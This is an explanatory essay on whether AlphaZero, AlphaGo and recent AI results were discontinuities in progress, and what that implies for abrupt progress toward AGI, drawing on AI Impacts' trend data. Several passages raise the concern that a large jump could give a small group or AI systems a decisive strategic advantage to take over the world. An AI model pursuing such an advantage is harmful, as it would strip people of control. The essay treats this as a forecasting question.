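# The "awesome AlphaZero" argument for abrupt progress toward general AI

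## The argument and what AlphaZero did

The "awesome AlphaZero" argument is that the success of one program, AlphaZero, is a reason to expect a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work. DeepMind, a Google-owned AI company in London, presented AlphaZero in December 2017. Starting from random play, the program reached a superhuman level at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours of training, and it then defeated a leading program in each game. The argument's name and wording come from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a survey of reasons for expecting abrupt progress. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, published the survey on 23 February 2018 and last updated it in May 2020.

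AI Impacts states the argument in two sentences. It had "heard the claim" that AlphaZero was a discontinuity, at least in playing several games with the same system and perhaps by other measures. If so, the group infers, similar technologies would be "unusually likely to produce discontinuities". AI Impacts names nobody who holds this view, does not hold it itself, and had not checked whether AlphaZero was a discontinuity.

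### How to size a jump

A discontinuity, in AI Impacts' sense, is one advance that puts a measure of progress well above what its past trend predicted. The group sizes it in years: how long would the old rate of progress have needed to produce the same improvement? AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives a worked example. Some measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later a new development takes it to 800. The gain is 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate, and since five years really did go by, the discontinuity is 95 years:

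(800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large, so even this example is slightly too small to count as large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was regular enough that the new point clearly departs from it.

If the measure had been rising by 20 units a year, the same 200 units would be a jump of only five years. The size of a jump also depends heavily on how one draws the old trend, which AI Impacts admits is a matter of judgement. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time in size if one expects ships to grow exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if one fits a hyperbolic curve. AI Impacts also excludes the first step on any measure that starts from zero, because otherwise the first scooter of a given brand would count as infinitely many years of progress in scooters of that brand. So showing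 that AlphaZero jumped ahead in playing several games with one system requires an earlier record of systems doing that.

Abrupt progress in this sense is different from fast progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a "slow takeoff" as one in which economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Such growth would be extremely fast by historical standards, but it need not involve any discontinuity.

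AI Impacts was concerned about the size of the jump because a large one could concentrate power. Grace (2018) introduced AI Impacts' list in *Will AI see sudden progress?* by first asking whether advanced AI would let a small group of people or AI systems take over the world. Grace thought this could happen without a step change, but that it was less likely. Suppose one laboratory is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If progress is smooth, its lead amounts to three months of ordinary improvement, which is not much. If its next system instead makes a 100-year jump, the laboratory is a century ahead at the previous rate of progress and has three months to use that advantage. A lead big enough to settle the contest permanently is called a "decisive strategic advantage". AI Impacts thinks such an advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity, so how much planning it deserves depends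 on how likely the discontinuity is.

Researchers still disagree about whether progress will be abrupt. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that some new kind of AI will need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seeming irrelevant to far surpassing humans, and that this will give it a decisive strategic advantage. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), leans against abrupt progress, arguing that large jumps are rare in fields where many people are already working hard.

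### How AlphaZero learns

The chess programs that AlphaZero had to beat were built on decades of human expertise. Stockfish, the winner of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, scores a position by adding up features chosen by experts, such as material, king safety and trapped pieces. It searches tens of millions of positions a second and uses many chess-specific tricks to skip unpromising lines. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which used none of this chess-specific knowledge except the rules.

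AlphaZero instead uses a neural network and a search. The network takes a board position *s* and outputs a list of probabilities **p** over the possible moves and a number *v* that estimates how the game will end (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win). Before training, both outputs are worthless.

The search, a version of Monte Carlo tree search, uses the network to look ahead. It runs a fixed number of simulations from the current position, 800 per move during training. Each simulation follows one line of play, at each step favouring moves that earlier simulations have seldom tried, that the network gives a high probability and that have led to positions of high estimated value. The number of times the search tried each move from the current position determines a new list of probabilities, **π**, from which AlphaZero picks its move.

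The list **π** is generally better than **p**, because there is lookahead behind it. The difference can be very large. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on learning programs and games, puts the contribution of search in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go alone, at around 2000 points of Elo rating. (Elo is a scale of playing strength on which a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%.)

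Training turns this difference into progress. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game until the rules decide the result, *z*. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's parameters *θ* slightly so as to reduce the quantity

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The squared term is the error in the predicted result. The middle term shrinks as the network's move probabilities get closer to those of the search, and the last term keeps the parameters from growing too large. The network thus learns to produce in one pass roughly what the search needed 800 simulations to find. The search uses the network, so it improves too, and its better move probabilities become the next training targets. Silver and colleagues call this learning *tabula rasa*, or from a blank slate, because it uses no human games.

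AlphaZero still relied on some human input. The programmers supplied the rules, a grid-shaped encoding of the board, a cap on the length of games and the typical number of legal moves, which they used to set the amount of random exploration. Apart from that exploration setting, Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, network design and search settings for all three games, but they trained a separate network for each. The network that beat Stockfish could not play Go, so AI Impacts' phrase "same system" has to mean the learning method rather than a single trained player.

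### The 2017 results

For each game, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 first-generation TPUs (Google's own AI chips) to generate self-play games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. During training, they compared AlphaZero with a benchmark program in games at one second per move. They then held matches of 100 games at one minute per move.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark during training | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Lee |
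| Training time to pass it | 4 hours | under 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Full training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Opponent in the match | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero (3 days' training) |
| Wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

Elmo was the reigning computer shogi champion, and AlphaGo Lee was the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the chess match, AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on 64 processor threads.

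AlphaZero won by quite different margins in the three games. If a draw counts as half a win, it scored 64% in chess, 91% in shogi and 60% in Go, which correspond to Elo leads of roughly 100, 400 and 70 points. The chess figure may somewhat understate AlphaZero's lead because, as Silver and colleagues remark, frequent draws between strong players compress the Elo scale.

A year later, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) reported a fuller evaluation. The training times for chess and shogi were about the same as before, but those for Go were longer. The system took 30 hours to pass AlphaGo Lee and trained on Go for 13 days in all. In a new chess match of 1,000 games, it won 155 and lost six.

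### The argument in premises

AI Impacts' two sentences leave several steps unstated. Spelled out, the argument is something like this:

1. AlphaZero put some measure of game-playing ability well above what the past trend predicted.
2. That measure was one that people had already been working to improve.
3. One such jump makes further jumps likelier in similar technologies.
4. AGI is similar enough to AlphaZero for the raised likelihood to extend to it.
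5. Therefore a jump on the way to AGI is likelier than the general record of technology would suggest.

AI Impacts includes the premise about earlier work only in its replies, not in its statement of the argument. But the argument depends on it, because performance on a measure that everyone has neglected can jump when a competent team first works on it. Such a jump would be poor evidence about AGI, which a great many people are working on.

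The conclusion is modest because it compares two likelihoods without estimating either. Someone could accept all four premises and still think a jump improbable, if the starting likelihood was very low and AlphaZero raised it only a little.

### Two readings of "abrupt"

People are often impressed by AlphaZero for different reasons. AI Impacts' wording concerns the jump over earlier programs. To assess that jump, one plots the best performance any system had reached by each year and checks whether AlphaZero lies far above the earlier trend.

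The popular version of the argument is based on how quickly AlphaZero improved within a single training run. Klein's Chess.com report, *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, stressed that AlphaZero had needed only four hours to "learn" chess. LLRX's *1500 Years Versus 4 Hours* (2025), by the legal technology writer Jerry Lawson, compares those hours with fifteen centuries of human play and suggests that AGI may be closer than most people believe. *AGI Ruin* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AGI endangers humanity, uses AlphaZero's speed more carefully. Yudkowsky writes that AlphaZero "blew past all accumulated human knowledge about Go" after about a day of self-play, and concludes that neither human ability nor human learning speed will limit AGI and that events may not unfold slowly enough for people to react. Yudkowsky had already drawn a similar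 lesson from AlphaGo Zero in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*.

Either claim could be true without the other. A program that trained for one afternoon, starting from random moves, and ended up one Elo point stronger than Stockfish would have climbed as steeply as AlphaZero but barely advanced the state of the art. If a program instead trained for three years and ended up 1,000 points ahead, its climb would have been slow, but everyone else would see an enormous jump on the day of its release. AI Impacts' method of counting years of past progress measures the jump over earlier programs, not the length of a training run.

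The two readings also need different evidence. The argument from the jump over earlier programs depends largely on the history of game-playing programs before 2017. That history hardly matters to the argument from the climb, since nobody disputes that the climb took four hours (although four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years of work for one chip). This second argument depends on whether an AGI would come out of the same kind of training run, one that starts from nothing and passes through the human range before anyone has had time to respond.

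### AI Impacts' replies

AI Impacts makes two replies about AlphaZero's jump over earlier programs. First, playing several games with the same system may not be a measure that anyone cared enough about to work on, though AI Impacts had not looked into this. Second, AlphaZero may have been a large discontinuity, but if it was the only one among recent advances on many fronts, AI Impacts doubts that it raises the expectation of jumps in AI by much and sees no particular reason to expect one in any other specific area, including AGI.

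The group would consider discontinuities around AGI more likely if recent AI progress turned out to include at least one substantial discontinuity in a measure that had been a focus of earlier effort. "Substantial" is a fairly low bar if it means what it does in AI Impacts' historical investigation, where it covers any jump of ten years or more.

If both did hold, AI Impacts expects it might raise its estimate of the chance of abrupt progress by more than one extra case would justify. Many people who think about AI expect abrupt progress, but the group had found no good explicit argument for their view. A confirmed jump would be some evidence that they were right, for reasons nobody had yet put into words.

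## Whether AlphaZero was ahead of earlier trends

AI Impacts did not check the argument's first two premises, which are that AlphaZero was well above trend on some measure and that people had already been working to improve that measure. Whether these premises hold depends on the game. Chess is a good place to start because it has a long record of earlier programs, and programmers had been trying hard to improve them for decades.

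### Chess

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. It takes the best program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, assumes a straight-line trend, and finds no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. It does find a four-year jump in 2008, when Deep Rybka 3 took the lead, but part of that came from hardware, because the association moved some programs to a much faster computer at the same time. The study does not cover AlphaZero, which ran on chips that Google did not sell. It therefore establishes the trend but does not show whether AlphaZero was ahead of it.

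In January 2018, Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten compared AlphaZero with the earlier trend in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*. He had argued that chess programs improve along a straight line, and some readers objected that AlphaZero had broken that trend. Felten replied that Stockfish was rated around 3400 Elo and AlphaZero perhaps 3500, while the historical growth rate was about 50 points a year. On those figures, AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish equaled two years of progress at the historical rate.

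The 100-point lead agrees with the 2017 match. If a player takes a share *s* of the points, the implied Elo lead is

*d* = 400 · log₁₀(*s* / (1 − *s*))

and AlphaZero's 64% gives almost exactly 100. But AI Impacts' method also subtracts the time that really went by, and AlphaZero's opponent was not new. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish 8 came out on 1 November 2016, about 1.1 years before DeepMind presented AlphaZero. That leaves a discontinuity of less than a year:

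100 / 50 − 1.1 = 0.9

Even this may be generous, since the match conditions did not suit Stockfish. Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* includes a reply from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, who complained that a fixed minute per move wasted the code that decides when to spend more time on a move, and that Stockfish was running more search threads than anyone had properly tested. Its hash table, the memory in which a program stores positions it has already examined, was also much too small. Gary Linscott, another Stockfish developer, called the table's one gigabyte "far too low" in the forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*. A user in another thread, *SF was more seriously handicapped than I thought*, estimated from only 200 games that an overloaded table lowered Stockfish's rating by 56 Elo. If that is about right, this one setting accounts for more than half of AlphaZero's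 lead.

DeepMind answered most of these complaints a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), which describes a 1,000-game match with three hours per player plus 15 seconds per move. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete 2018) reports that Stockfish now had a 32-gigabyte hash table and tables of perfect endgame play. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest, which gave it 57.45% of the points, or a lead of 52 Elo. ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* (2018) gives 104, which does not fit the score. DeepMind also tested AlphaZero against a development version of Stockfish from 13 January 2018, and Pete describes the results as virtually identical.

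| Opponent | Elo lead | Years at 50 Elo a year | Age of opponent in years | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8, 2017 match | 100 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Stockfish 8, 1,000-game match | 52 | 1.0 | about 1.2 | −0.2 |
| January 2018 Stockfish | about 52 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

So AlphaZero was at most about a year ahead in chess, a tenth of the lead that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. The lead would be even smaller if the earlier trend was faster. When the Stockfish team announced version 14, it said the program had gained about 80 Elo a year over the previous five years. However, some of that progress came after AlphaZero and drew on positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that set out to replicate it, so 50 Elo a year is a safer estimate of the earlier pace. A user in the forum thread *Stockfish 8* played 400 games between that version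 and the previous release and found a gap of 94 Elo, about as large as AlphaZero's lead in the 2017 match.

### Draws and the ceiling in chess

One reason these figures may understate AlphaZero is the number of draws. If the draws in the 1,000-game match are left out, the formula gives a lead of 565 points instead of 52. The usual trend of 50 points a year includes draws, so the 565 points should be compared with earlier progress measured without them. Stockfish 8 beat Stockfish 7 by 138 games to 32 in the forum test, which comes to 254 points without the draws. By this measure, AlphaZero's lead was worth a little over two releases of Stockfish, which were coming out roughly once a year. That suggests a lead of about two years, before allowing for the age of Stockfish 8, though the comparison is rough because the forum games were much faster than DeepMind's.

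The other reason is that perfect play sets an upper limit on ratings. Felten considers a player that makes a mistake in only half of its games. Against a perfect opponent it will at least draw the other half, so it scores at least a quarter of the points, and its rating is at most about 200 below perfection. Felten cites research by Ken Regan that puts perfect play at around 3600. If that is right, no program in 2017 could have led Stockfish by more than 200 points, or four years of progress, so AlphaZero could not have made a ten-year jump.

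The ceiling seems to have been higher than that. The Stockfish team put version 14 at least 400 Elo above Stockfish 7, and so perhaps 300 above the version that AlphaZero played. Ratings from different test conditions do not add up exactly, but there was evidently room to improve beyond AlphaZero. Rating differences are still likely to be somewhat compressed at this level. AlphaZero beat Stockfish even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and Pete reports that Stockfish began to outscore it only with thirty times as much time as AlphaZero. This is surprising for a lead of 52 points, unless extra thinking time adds little at this level. The chess evidence therefore counts against a jump of ten years, but less strongly than it would in a game with more room for improvement.

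### Shogi

AlphaZero's lead was much larger in shogi, at about 400 Elo. It did just as well under the better match conditions of the 2018 rerun, winning 91.2% of the games. When Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time, it still won 46% of the games. Computer shogi was also an established field, with its world championship already in its 27th edition.

The number of years that 400 points represents depends on how fast shogi programs had been improving. At the chess rate of 50 points a year, AlphaZero would have been about eight years ahead, less a few months because Elmo was already that old. At 100 points a year it would have been four years ahead, and at 200 only two. A ten-year jump requires a trend below 40 points a year, and a hundred-year jump requires one below four. Such slow progress would be odd in a field whose programs had, as Silver and colleagues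 remark, only recently beaten human champions. A jump of several years, but less than ten, seems most likely, though confirming it would require a ratings history for shogi like the one AI Impacts used for chess. Of the three games, shogi provides the best evidence that AlphaZero itself was ahead of trend.

### Go and the earlier leap by AlphaGo

AlphaZero may not have advanced the state of the art in Go. It led by 70 to 80 Elo over a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for only three days. DeepMind had trained another version for 40 days, and Silver and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they had not tried to reproduce a training run of that length.

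The more plausible jump in Go came two years earlier, when the original AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. *Learning to Play* says Go programs had been stuck around strong amateur level for years, and experts expected grandmaster play to take at least another decade. When DeepMind published the result in January 2016, Yudkowsky said it broke from the trend by at least a decade. That would make AlphaGo a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, and it came in a game that people had already worked on seriously. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, a growing number of programmers had been working on Go full time since about 1990.

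Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thought AlphaGo's reported performance was perhaps a few years early, but not obviously a departure from the trend after allowing for hardware, data and effort. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while a rival effort at Facebook had one or two. Other programs had also begun to improve quickly by using neural networks, and Facebook's had gained two or three amateur grades within months. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated from the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early. Progress then slowed, so the same extrapolation in 2014 would probably have given a later date.

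According to Computer-go.info, one event in November 2014 used laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo played Fan Hui on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. Brundage pointed out that more hardware alone took AlphaGo from about 2200 Elo to well over 3000, roughly from amateur to professional strength. A plot of the best Go program in each year will therefore show a big jump in 2015, but the jump will be smaller if the plot holds hardware constant. AI Impacts' chess data come from standard hardware, so they are better compared with the constant-hardware plot.

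### What computing power does to a trend

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how the performance of AlphaZero's method changes with computing power. Jones chose Hex, a game where two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, because enlarging the board makes it harder. Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved copies at intervals during training, played them against one another and recorded the best strength reached with each amount of computation.

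On every board, the curve was flat at first, while play was still random, then climbed steadily and levelled off at perfect play. During the climb, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo, and a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two games in three. Jones found no spikes, which might have meant that a network had suddenly hit on some key insight. Jones says this could be a peculiarity of Hex, but according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found similar behaviour in Connect Four and Pentago, two other fairly simple games.

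Even if performance rises smoothly with computing power, it can jump over time. Suppose the Hex figure held for chess, and a newcomer used a hundred times as much computation for training as anyone before it. It would gain 1,000 Elo, or 20 years of progress at 50 points a year, in one step and without any new idea. At the same rate, AlphaZero's lead over Elmo would have required only about six times the computation. These figures are only illustrative, since Stockfish and Elmo did not learn the way AlphaZero did. But AlphaZero's self-play used 5,000 chips, so a jump over programs written by small teams could easily reflect DeepMind's budget as much as its method.

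### Several games with one system

AI Impacts names playing several games with the same system as its measure. AlphaZero used one learning method but a separate network for each game, so the fair comparison is with earlier methods that people trained from scratch on each game. Much work of this kind already existed. Around 2000, Beal and Smith used one self-play method to learn piece values in both chess and shogi, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge.

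The closest thing to a trend comes from Atari video games. Researchers trained separate copies of the same program on different games, usually 49 to 57 in all, and reported the median score on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a professional game tester's score. Brundage first extrapolated these scores in early 2016. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage 2018) gives the best median for 2016 as about 150% and the forecast for the end of 2017, made by extending the line by eye, as 300% to 500%. Ape-X reached 434%, but the best result with about as much computing power as the 2016 systems had used was 223%. So researchers did put sustained effort into improving these scores, and the best score in the year of AlphaZero was within the forecast range. AlphaZero itself did not play Atari games, so it has no score on this measure.

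Academic researchers had worked on general game playing in board games since at least the 1990s, and from 2005 they held an annual competition. Their aim was to build one program that could play many games from their rules alone. Silver and colleagues call the resulting programs "comparatively weak" beside specialised ones. AlphaZero was vastly stronger, but its task was different. A general game player gets the rules of an unfamiliar game shortly before it has to play, while AlphaZero had hours or days of training on thousands of chips for each game. Putting both on one graph would mix the effect of a better method with the effect of much easier conditions.

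AlphaZero made a very big jump on at least one measure, the strength of chess programs that learn by playing themselves. Among the predecessors that Silver and colleagues list is Meep, which won 13 of 15 games against international masters. Its designers chose the features it looked at, but it learned their weights from random starting values. Giraffe reached a similar standard in 2015. International masters have ratings of around 2400, so AlphaZero was about 1,000 points stronger two years later. Even if self-taught programs had been improving by 50 points a year, as chess programs in general were, AlphaZero would have been some 18 years ahead of trend. This figure is very rough, because human and computer ratings are not on quite the same scale. But Giraffe was a master's thesis by one student, Matthew Lai, who later joined the AlphaZero team, and the second premise is meant to rule out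 this kind of jump.

A stricter measure would be the number of major board games in which one learning method beats the best specialised program. AlphaGo Zero had done this in Go earlier in 2017, and in the same year another group used a similar method to improve on the best programs in Hex. AlphaZero then added chess and shogi. This record covers only a few months, with nothing before it, so there was no earlier trend for AlphaZero to depart from. AI Impacts does not count such first steps up from zero.

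## How often technologies jump, and what one case adds

If AlphaZero, or AlphaGo before it, did jump ten years or more ahead of trend, how much that should raise expectations about AGI depends on the base rate of such jumps across technologies.

### AI Impacts' survey

AI Impacts collected historical data on 38 trends, from the height of the tallest structure to deaths from syphilis, to estimate the base rate of abrupt progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that ten events caused large robust discontinuities, meaning clear jumps of at least 100 years of progress. 32% of the trends had at least one such jump.

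The nuclear bomb is the best known of the ten. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives had doubled twice, from roughly half that of TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That added eleven more doublings at once, which AI Impacts equates to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace notes that physicists had only recently discovered fission, and that the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on developing the bomb. There may have been no jump in cost-effectiveness, however, because AI Impacts could not establish that nuclear weapons produced the same explosion more cheaply.

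The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, came about differently. Alcock and Brown crossed in around 16 hours, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 351 years in the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic. But aeroplanes had been improving gradually since 1903. Grace estimates that the Wright brothers' first machine would have been only about six years ahead of ships if it had been able to cross the ocean. It could fly only a few hundred feet, so the next 16 years of improvements in speed did not affect the transatlantic record until planes had the range to cross, and the record then reflected all of them at once. Someone plotting the speed and range of aeroplanes could have predicted the jump.

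Large robust jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.001 per trend per year, or one per trend every thousand years, yet they made up about 14% of the total progress in an average trend. Their share is so large because each one delivers a century or more of progress at once. The yearly rate implies a chance of about 1% that a particular measure of AI progress will jump in the next ten years. The 14% is more relevant to whether AGI will arrive by a jump, whenever it arrives, because AGI is a level of progress rather than a date.

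Both figures are probably too high for an ordinary technology. AI Impacts mostly chose trends because somebody thought they might have jumped, and it describes the results as a loose upper bound. It may also have missed some jumps, which would make the figures too low, because it studied certain trends for only part of their history. The yearly rate also depends on how one averages. When AI Impacts pooled all the years of all the trends, it got about 0.02% a year instead of 0.1%, largely because a few series go back thousands of years with very poor data.

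Grace nevertheless concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that there were few. Later the group received better suggestions and came across other jumps without looking for them.

Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of growth. Fifteen of the trends changed rate fairly sharply at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For instance, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year until 1987, when a new ceramic raised it by 140 years' worth of progress at that rate. It then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace calls the link between jumps and changes in growth rate a quick observation that needs checking.

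The survey also allows a rough test of the argument's third premise, that one jump makes further jumps more likely. Of the 20 trends with any jump of ten years or more, 14 had at least two. But of the 12 with a large robust jump, only two had a second such jump. The repeated smaller and less robust jumps may just reflect noise in some series. These figures also cover only repeats within a single trend, whereas the AlphaZero argument is that a jump in one measure of AI makes a jump in a different measure more likely.

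### An estimate from a less selective list

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had suggested cases to AI Impacts, later tried to avoid the selection problem. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps, and judged each one mainly from its article. Nineteen had plausibly jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps looked big (24% of the list). Sempere guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would be four in 50, from which he estimated a roughly 10% chance that a technology has a large, robust jump at some point in its history. He raised this to 30% for AI, partly because he thought OpenAI's language model GPT-3 might have been a jump, but said he had not reached this figure in a principled way.

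One reader who had worked on the AI Impacts survey compared the two lists and found seven technologies that AI Impacts had also studied and that Sempere had rated as plausible big jumps. Three of the seven had large, robust jumps, so the guess of a third was about right. The same reader pointed out that some entries are very broad. "Robotics" covers many technologies, and one of them is likely to have jumped even if jumps are rare. Another reader objected that Sempere had counted the transistor among the twelve. Figures compiled by the economist William Nordhaus show that computing power per dollar improved at almost the same rate before and after the modern type of transistor appeared in 1959.

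On GPT-3, critics replied that OpenAI had found a regular relationship between a language model's size and its performance and then paid for a bigger model, so any jump would be a jump in spending. One critic calculated that the trend in computing power for AI was so steep that even a secret project with 10,000 times the usual budget would have been slightly less than four years ahead of it. Applying the 10% to AGI is also a problem because that figure covers a technology's entire history, and the chance of a jump at one particular stage must be smaller.

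A more sweeping objection was that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress is nearly useless, because with enough hindsight someone can find a smooth curve behind almost anything, including the Industrial Revolution. On this view, it is better to ask whether the effects were abrupt for the people who had to respond to them.

### What one jump is worth

An invented example shows why AI Impacts doubted that a lone jump should change expectations much. Suppose someone watches 30 measures of AI performance for ten years, and that each measure has the same chance *r* of jumping in any given year. There are then 300 opportunities for a jump, and

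P(at least one jump) = 1 − (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰

P(exactly one jump) = 300 · *r* · (1 − *r*)²⁹⁹

The observer wants to know whether AI has the ordinary 0.1% chance of a jump each year or is a jump-prone field with a 1% chance.

| What the observer learns | Chance if *r* is 0.1% | Chance if *r* is 1% | Which rate it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one jump occurred | 26% | 95% | The higher, by 3.7 to 1 |
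| Exactly one jump occurred | 22% | 15% | The lower, by 1.5 to 1 |
| Exactly two jumps occurred | 3% | 22% | The higher, by 6.7 to 1 |

Finding exactly one jump among all 30 measures counts against the higher rate, which predicts about three. If the observer initially gave the jumpy hypothesis a 10% chance, this finding would lower it to 7%. Hearing only that there had been at least one jump would instead raise it to 29%.

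In practice, people seldom check all the measures. They hear about AlphaZero because it was striking, while measures that stay on trend don't make the news. With 300 measures instead of 30, there would be a 95% chance of at least one jump in ten years even at the lower rate, so news of a jump would be almost no evidence for the higher one. With only three measures, exactly one jump would favour the higher rate by nearly 8 to 1. Without knowing how many measures stayed on trend, one cannot tell whether the striking case makes it more or less likely that the field is prone to jumps.

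### AI's record since the argument

AI Impacts wanted to see a jump of ten years or more in recent AI, on a measure that people had been working on. Its survey found none in its two AI trends, chess and image recognition. The neural network AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, though that trend rested on just two previous years of results.

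The strongest candidate since then is mathematics. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Mathematicians had therefore resolved at most 31 in those 34 years, or 0.91 a year, which puts the six months ahead of trend by at least

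32 / 0.91 − 0.5 ≈ 35 years

This would be a moderate discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale, or a large one if the earlier total was ten or less. It is also a clear departure, since the previous record for one year was four. The measure is not neglected either, because these are the open problems that mathematicians write about most.

It is less clear that there was a single advance. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* traces the wave to May 2026, when OpenAI published a counterexample to a geometric conjecture that had been open since 1946. By August, AI in mathematics was in the news almost every day. An Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models settled the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. So several systems from rival companies account for the 35 years. If four of them contributed equally, each would account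 for less than nine years, which is below AI Impacts' threshold.

OpenAI's release of 6 October comes closest to a single event. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), one unreleased model produced all 372 results, almost always with a single agent working from a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the results solved 90 problems from a list of 500 that AI models had judged the most important. If the problems on that list had been solved at the same rate as djbinder's problems, 90 of them would amount to about 20 years of progress. But less famous problems may well be solved faster, and by October the trend was already much steeper than a year before. The model may also have found these results over a longer period before OpenAI released them together.

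djbinder drew up the list after the wave had begun, and probably would not have done so if nothing remarkable had happened in mathematics. That is the same selection that makes AI Impacts' figures an upper bound. There may also have been a threshold, as with the transatlantic flight. AI systems reached the level of the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025. Further improvement would not show up in a count of famous problems solved until a system was good enough to solve one.

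Fast-rising scores on new benchmarks cannot settle whether AI progress has jumped ahead of its earlier trend. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%, and by November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems run by the research group Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Designers choose tasks that current models cannot do, so scores start near zero, with no earlier trend to compare against, and rise quickly once models reach the right level. A jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier pace could not show up later either, because at Tier 4's average of about 80 points a year it would take 800 points on a scale that stops at 100.

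### Longer series

Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines 37 benchmarks, provides a longer record. In spring 2026, Todd asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos, had broken the trend. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. On Epoch's version it appeared to be on trend, although that estimate was converted from Anthropic's figures.

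METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a fuller analysis in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The main result, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), was that scores on Anthropic's index had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. Even if all of Anthropic's extra progress had come from one model, the jump would be 0.9 years, or 1.8 at the top of the interval.

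METR mainly found a change of rate. Changes of rate and jumps often coincided in Grace's survey, so one might expect a small jump as well. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) looked for one by redrawing METR's graph. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the data quite well, though METR's analysis is evidence against a jump without a change of rate.

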